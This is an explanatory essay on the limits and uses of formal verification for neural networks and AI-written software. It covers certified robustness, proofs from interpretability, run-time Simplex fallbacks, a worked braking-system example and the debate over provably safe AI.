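*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether GPT-2's most likely next token stays the same when each number in the input's embeddings changes by up to 0.002. GPT-2 is a 2019 language model whose small version has 124 million weights. The paper's method certified 45 of 50 samples when it compared the leading token with only the 19 next most likely tokens, and 20 of 50 when it compared that token with the whole vocabulary.

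These certificates are weaker than proofs because they rely on an error term that the team estimated by sampling and then doubled as a precaution. A search for counterexamples found none. Only the results about the first layer are fully proved. For example, at half that radius, the token that part of the layer weights most heavily provably stays the same in 70% of cases.

The neighbourhoods are also very small. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% as large as the smallest change that would turn one token into another. So even a complete proof would cover only one text that a user could type, plus nearby lists of numbers that correspond to no text.

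*BEAVER* (2025) fixes the prompt and computes guaranteed bounds on the probabilities of the model's possible answers. Suppose a tool has explored continuations with a total probability of 95%, and those that break some rule add up to 2%. The probability that the model breaks the rule is then between 2% and 7%, whatever the remaining continuations contain. The tool examines every sequence whose probability exceeds a set tolerance.

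*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) checks a limited set of continuations for properties that involve time, such as the probability that an answer eventually contains a certain word.

These methods avoid the problem of distance, but they need a rule that a computer can check, such as "contains no email address" rather than "is not harmful". A bound for one prompt also doesn't apply to other prompts. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^4,814 prompts of the maximum length. Anthropic's proofs about software libraries cover far more inputs, but they rely on invariants, and nobody knows a comparable invariant for a language model.

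### Proofs from explanations

One possible source of such an invariant is *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's weights produce its answers. Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by training very small transformers to return the largest number in a list and proving lower bounds on their accuracy.

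Running the network on every possible list can always give such a bound. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. If somebody works out that one part of the network gives most weight to the largest number and another part copies that number to the output, a proof can instead consist of checking, roughly, that the network gives the larger number enough extra weight in each of the 64² = 4,096 possible pairs, and that the copying works. The number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the list, while the number of pairs stays the same.

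Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network gave shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for comparing explanations and lists later work on it by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation is usually only approximately true. The part of the weights it doesn't explain looks like noise, so a proof has to allow for the worst case, and the worst cases add up. Even in their toy task, this made short proofs hard to find. They studied only one-layer networks that lack several components of real language models, and their proofs led to no new insights about how the networks work.

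*BlockCert* (2025) shows how the errors could accumulate in a deeper model. It replaces each of a transformer's blocks with a simplified version. If the replacement for block i adds an error of at most εᵢ, and each later block j can magnify an error by a factor of at most Lⱼ, then the final error is at most the sum, over all blocks i, of εᵢ times the product of the later Lⱼ. Lean has checked this theorem. For 22 blocks that each add an error of 0.001, the bound is 0.022 if no block magnifies errors, but almost 4,200 if every block can double them.

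The researchers couldn't prove useful limits on the magnification for real models over all inputs, so their machine-checked theorem assumes them. Its premises rest on errors measured on a sample of prompts, and the researchers say they offer no formal guarantee for every input.

### True properties that may have no short proof

A bound that is too loose may mean only that nobody has found the right argument, but a network can also have a true property that no short argument establishes. The reason comes from a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues, recounted by Vorobyov and Ilyushin. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying networks with ReLU units is NP-complete by showing that a network can encode *3-SAT*, a standard logic problem.

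The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is true. A typical clause is "x or y or not z". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(z − x − y) is 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so it needs a penalty for those. The expression x − 2·ReLU(x − 1/2) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A network can add up the clause terms and one penalty for each variable. The total is never negative, and it is 0 only for inputs that solve the puzzle. So the property "the output is always positive" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

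A single input can show that a property of a neural network is false, but a proof that the property is true has to rule out every possible counterexample. Suppose every true property had a short proof, with a length that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Then every 3-SAT puzzle without a solution would also have a short proof of that fact, because these puzzles can be encoded as network properties. NP would then equal coNP, which most experts think is false. If they are right, every sound proof system leaves some true properties of networks without a short proof, so even an ideal prover could not find one.

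This limit depends on the unproven conjecture that NP and coNP differ, whereas researchers have proved the lower bound for programs on x86-style memory. Proving the conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP. Even if NP and coNP do differ, the limit may not affect any network that people train for a practical purpose.

Experiments with real tools are suggestive at best:

- Of 60,000 robustness problems about the specially trained image networks described earlier and wider versions of them, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 undecided after 1,000 seconds each. A better method might still find short proofs for all of these.
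- Four tools decided all 100 of the competition's networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles, which have up to 100 variables. Being able to encode a hard problem doesn't make a network of moderate size hard to verify.
- A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. The difficulty therefore depends partly on how the weights happen to carry out the function.

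Large networks may plausibly have useful properties that lack short proofs. Training rewards correct answers on examples, whether or not anyone could explain the resulting structure, so a property might hold only because thousands of small effects happen to cancel out. But a network that does well on new examples has presumably learned some regularity, which could be the basis of a proof. Work by Gross and colleagues supports this possibility for toy networks, and also shows how the behavior left unexplained makes short proofs harder. Nobody knows whether learned regularities or chance cancellations matter more in a large language model.

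### Future inputs and people's reactions

People often most want to know how a network will do on inputs that don't exist yet. Suppose a detector gets 99% of 10,000 test images right. If the test images and next year's images are independent random draws from the same source, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the detector's accuracy next year will be at least 97.7%. Lean could check every step of that calculation.

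The premise about the source is an empirical claim. It may fail if the car is sold in a snowier country, the manufacturer changes the camera, or clothing fashions change. It certainly fails if somebody chooses images to fool the detector. Robustness proofs cover deliberate changes, but only small changes to specified images, which can't include images that haven't been taken yet.

Some claims also depend on what people do with the output. The makers of a medical chatbot may want to show that no patient will take a dangerous dose because of its advice. They might be able to prove that it never recommends more than the maximum in a published table, but they would have to study patients to find out whether people read the whole answer, understand it and follow it.

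An ideal prover could work out how careful patients would have to be for the chatbot to be safe. But people may change their behaviour as they get used to a system. A driver who watches the road closely in the first week with an automatic braking system may pay much less attention after a year without an incident, so a premise based on a study of new users could later become false.

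## Redesign and run-time checks where proof falls short

When engineers can't prove a property of a system as it stands, they can change the system, settle for a weaker claim, or leave some of the checking until the system runs. Each choice has a price:

| Choice | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the system for verification | The full theorem | Work, compatibility and sometimes speed |
| Restrict its features or inputs | A theorem about everything it still accepts | Users lose what it no longer accepts |
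| Prove a weaker theorem | A guarantee without changing the system | Some unwanted behaviour stays possible |
| Check each result | A guarantee for every accepted answer, whatever produced it | Time on every run, and no answer if the check fails |
| Monitor the assumptions | A warning when the theorem stops applying | Sensors, false alarms and the need for a safe response |

### Changing the system or the claim

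Rewriting a program can make its proof much shorter, because proof effort seems to grow faster than code size. The online essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates, from limited data mostly about seL4, that effort grows with the square of the number of lines. At that rate, if 10,000 lines take 20 person-years, 100,000 lines take 2,000. Splitting the larger program into ten independent modules would reduce this to 200, plus the work of proving that the modules fit together. These figures describe proofs written by people, and AI provers may scale differently. The essay predicted that AI would speed up verification by a factor of 3 to 10 over the next few years. That already looks too low for cryptographic code, where Ho and colleagues cut the time from months to about a week.

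A verified rewrite also needs users. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, but few people use it. One reason is that programmers would have to rewrite their applications to switch from OpenSSL, the usual library. AI could do much of that rewriting and repair proofs when the code changes. The essay still predicts that organisations such as utilities will switch slowly, since they are often reluctant to install even critical security patches.

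Restricting a system usually takes less work. For some search problems, nobody can give a useful upper bound on how long the search will take, but a program can search for 10 seconds and then report that it found nothing. Engineers can prove that this program always replies in time, though it won't find answers to problems that need 12 seconds.

A weaker theorem can be enough when part of the system is beyond anyone's control. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. No one can verify the patient's behavior, but if a doctor chooses a maximum hourly dose and the pump enforces it, engineers can prove that the pump never exceeds that dose, however often the patient presses the button.

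### Checking the result instead of the program

Suppose a program reports that 8,051 = 83 × 97. A checker can confirm this factorization by multiplying 83 by 97, comparing the product with 8,051 and checking that both factors are greater than 1. Only the checker has to be verified, by proving that if it accepts n, p and q, then p and q are greater than 1 and n = p × q. The factors could come from an AI system, a faulty program or a lucky guess. For numbers with hundreds of digits, finding factors can take an enormous amount of computing, while multiplying them takes a fraction of a second.

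The multiplication doesn't show that 83 and 97 are prime. If the customer wants prime factors, the program also has to supply evidence of that, called a *certificate*. For 83, the certificate could be the number 2 together with the factorisation 82 = 2 × 41. The checker divides some powers of 2 by 83 and looks at the remainders:

- 2⁸² leaves 1.
- 2⁴¹ leaves 82.
- 2² leaves 4.

Because 2⁸² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 83, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat after 82 steps, or after some smaller number that divides 82. The other two results rule out every smaller number, so the first 82 powers leave 82 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 82. Each of these numbers also leaves a remainder of 1 when raised to the 82nd power, which would be impossible if it shared a factor greater than 1 with 83, so 83 is prime. The argument also needs 41 to be prime,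 which the checker can confirm in the same way. Such certificates stay short even for very large primes.

Checkers need verification too. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013), Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues verified checkers based on those in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. One LEDA program pairs up as many points in a network as possible, using only existing links and no point twice. Its description and code fill 15 pages, while its checker fits on one. The verification showed that the checker never confirmed that the links were in the network, so it could accept pairings between unlinked points. One of the researchers used to argue that such checkers were simple enough to trust without verification.

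A checker depends on the specification, not on the program that produced the answer. One verified checker can therefore serve every sorting program, as *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* points out. Checking AI-written proofs is another example of result checking. Leonardo de Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean proofs had two verified checkers and would soon have a third.

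Result checking has limits. There is no known certificate that a photograph contains no pedestrian. Checking the output also can't reveal whether a program that correctly sorted a list secretly sent a copy to someone else. Nor does it guarantee that a program will ever produce an answer.

### Handing over to a verified controller

A system can still give the user an answer after a failed check if a simpler program can take over. Sha describes a sorting system with a fast unverified program and a slow verified one. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or remove any, and then checks their order. If the order is wrong or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

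The *Simplex* design applies this idea to machines such as aircraft and cars. It may be possible to check whether a vehicle could still recover after carrying out a steering command, even if there is no way to check whether the command is the right one. The design combines a high-performance controller that nobody has to verify, a simple verified fallback, and a decision module that chooses between them. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module can also return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

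The proof relies on the invariant that the system is always in R, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe. The decision module allows a command from the high-performance controller only if every state the command could lead to is in R. Otherwise the fallback acts, and a separate proof shows that it keeps the system in R. The system is therefore in R at the next step whichever controller acts. The argument doesn't depend on how the high-performance controller chooses its commands, so that controller can be a neural network of any size.

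The fallback does not always have a formal proof. The Boeing 777 backs up its complex main flight controller with a simpler one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Auto GCAS, which keeps military jets from flying into the ground, falls back on a predefined roll and pull. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), some engineers want thorough verification of the fallback and the decision logic, while others want designs that assume nothing about the fallback.

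*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks plans while it runs and keeps following the last plan that passed until a new one does. In a case study, the system provably prevented collisions among groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. For this to work, the check has to finish before the next command is due, and its model of the aircraft has to be accurate.

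Sha lists three things engineers must verify in any Simplex system: faults in the unverified part can't corrupt the verified part, the verified part always runs on time, and it works despite every fault in the fault model. Proofs of memory isolation like seL4's help with the first. The second needs a timing model, which is much harder to get for a modern processor.

### Monitoring the assumptions

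The premises of a theorem can become false while a system is running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing a contract for each learned component. The contract lists the conditions under which the component should work, such as sensor quality, weather and maximum delay, and the properties its output should then have. If a condition fails, the component should report "unknown" instead of passing on a guess as fact.

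A monitor can check only what sensors can measure, and its warning has to come early enough to be useful. A car can measure its grip while braking, but it may not detect a patch of ice until it is on the ice. The system also needs a safe way to respond, such as stopping, which a car can usually do but an aircraft in flight can't.

### A braking system

The following example combines these methods. All its numbers are illustrative and describe no real car. The braking system has three parts:

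- A neural network looks for pedestrians in camera images.
- A controller on another computer uses the network's reports to choose a speed, and sends commands to the brake unit over the car's internal network.
- A fallback program in the brake unit reads a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It brakes fully if there is an obstacle within 50 metres, or if no valid command has arrived for 0.2 seconds.

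For the neural network, the missing specification for pedestrians rules out a proof. Engineers can only measure how many pedestrians it misses in tests.

Engineers can't prove that every command from the controller reaches the brake unit within 0.2 seconds, because any accurate model of the network includes lost messages. Under the 0.2-second rule, they can instead prove that the brake unit starts braking if valid commands stop arriving. Each command must repeat a number that the brake unit sent in the last 0.2 seconds, so that delayed commands don't count as valid. Lost messages can now cause unnecessary stops, but they can't keep the car driving without instructions.

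For the fallback, the property is that the car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle. Suppose the car is travelling at v = 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the brakes take t = 0.4 seconds to reach full force after the obstacle comes within range, and they then slow the car by at least a = 5 m/s². The stopping distance is at most

vt + v²/(2a) = 8 + 40 = 48 metres,

which is less than 50. An AI prover could easily prove this, and could also prove that the program issues the braking command on time if it had a timing model of the processor.

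The LiDAR software has to detect the obstacle first. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector that provably finds any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the guarantee at 50 metres covers obstacles at least 0.6 metres high. It covers a box 0.3 metres high only within 20 metres, which is too close to stop in time. The specification must therefore include a minimum height.

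On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 4 m/s², making the premise about them false. The car would then need 58 metres to stop and would hit an obstacle 50 metres away at 8 m/s (29 km/h). If the car monitored its grip and reduced its top speed to 18 m/s, it could stop in 47.7 metres.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The fallback issues the braking command on time | Theorem, given a timing model of the processor |
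| The brake unit starts braking after 0.2 seconds without a valid command | Theorem, given a working clock |
| The LiDAR software finds every obstacle above the minimum height | Theorem, given correct laser readings |
| A car that meets the stated conditions stops within 48 metres | Theorem |
| The brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s² on this road | Measurement |
| The laser readings are correct in rain and fog | Measurement |
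| The neural network finds pedestrians | Measurement |
| Unnecessary stops are rare | Measurement |

The theorems don't cover a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead. Bansal and colleagues also assume stationary obstacles, though their guarantee extends to obstacles moving away from the car. The car still depends on the learned part to slow down early to avoid people who walk into the road.

The evidence from simulation is encouraging but narrow. Bansal and colleagues made a learned driving system miss a stationary obstacle in its lane. It crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer and in none with one. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, an earlier version of the safety layer braked too readily, and the system completed only one route in ten. With a new version that used the system's own lane detection to determine which obstacles mattered, it completed seven in ten.

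That improvement weakens the protection in one case. Bansal and colleagues prove that the new version keeps the earlier guarantee, but neither guarantee covers faults in lane detection. If the learned system misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane, the earlier version still brakes for the obstacle, but the new one may not. They acknowledge the extra risk and prove that the new version is never worse than having no safety layer.

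### How far does this approach reach?

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring verification into ordinary software engineering. The argument is mainly economic. For most software, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Cheap proofs change that calculation, and the growing amount of AI-written code gives people more reason to seek a substitute for human review. Kleppmann suspected that the limiting factor would soon be culture rather than technology.

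The essay on cyber resilience describes an obstacle that cheaper proofs only partly remove: everyone who uses a free library benefits from its verification, but its maintainers do most of the work. The large proofs of 2026 strongly support Kleppmann's claim about cost, but they are weaker evidence about adoption because AI developers chose and paid for the most prominent ones.

In a more ambitious proposal from 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people should build software, hardware and other infrastructure so that its safety is provable, and should run powerful AI only within limits that it provably can't break. Undecidability results don't refute this, because designers can choose systems that have proofs. People wouldn't have to trust the AI that designs a system, because it would have to supply a proof with each design, and a simple checker could reject the design if the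 proof failed.

Andrew Dickson replied in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that models of the physical world are too weak to support the guarantees people most want. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples was a DNA synthesis machine that would make only sequences proven safe. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the body's starting state and confirm that the physical machine matched the one described in the proof.

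Omohundro answered that safety proofs don't always need a simulation. Conservation of energy limits how far a frictionless spring can stretch, however long it moves. Engineers also build reliable bridges using approximate models and safety margins. For DNA synthesis, he suggested proving that the machine makes only sequences that an authority has digitally signed as safe. This is a good example of redesign because "the authority signed this sequence" is far easier to specify than "this sequence is harmless", though the authority still has to judge which sequences are harmless. Another critic objected that bridge-building rules work for engineers who want the bridge to stand, but someone who wanted it to fall could probably follow them and still make it fail.

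The results of 2026 favour Tegmark and Omohundro on software. AI systems proved properties of real programs and, in Antithesis's work on Raft, also helped write the models. Dickson had expected major AI help with modelling only from superintelligence, if at all, which now looks too pessimistic for software. But his main objection stands, because none of these proofs required a model of a human body, a crowd or a disease.

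Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular testing library for Python, supports verification as one method among many but criticises larger claims for it in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that the weights of even small language models are far beyond what verification tools can handle, and that adding a model of the world only moves the problem to showing that the model is accurate. He also doubts that explicit, verified software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Allowing only verified software would therefore mean giving up much of what makes AI useful.

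The Simplex design partly answers this, because it keeps the learned system and verifies the parts around it. It works only where people can say which outcomes are unacceptable and a simpler system can prevent them. That is possible for collisions with stationary obstacles, but no verified fallback gives good medical advice. Omohundro replies that AI can often turn what it has learned about a task into simple code with provable properties. The verified cryptography and compiler work of 2026 supports this for tasks with a precise specification, but not for recognising pedestrians. The neural-network proofs of 2026 are too narrow to overturn Hatfield-Dodds's point about weights.

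Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, accepts much of this criticism. He has largely given up on verifying learned components, and regards Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs as close to a negative result because such proofs would require too many resources for real models. He would rather use AI provers to strengthen ordinary infrastructure, and to restrict AI systems to submitting programs that provably meet a specification. He sees proof as one imperfect layer of defence among several, and expects side channels and bad specifications to still let some attacks through.

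Adding layers helps less if they fail together. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if most of the failures happen in thick fog that blinds both, the combined rate could be close to one in 1,000. An attacker can produce the same effect by finding an input that gets past every layer. Proof is a useful addition to testing partly because the two tend to fail for different reasons.
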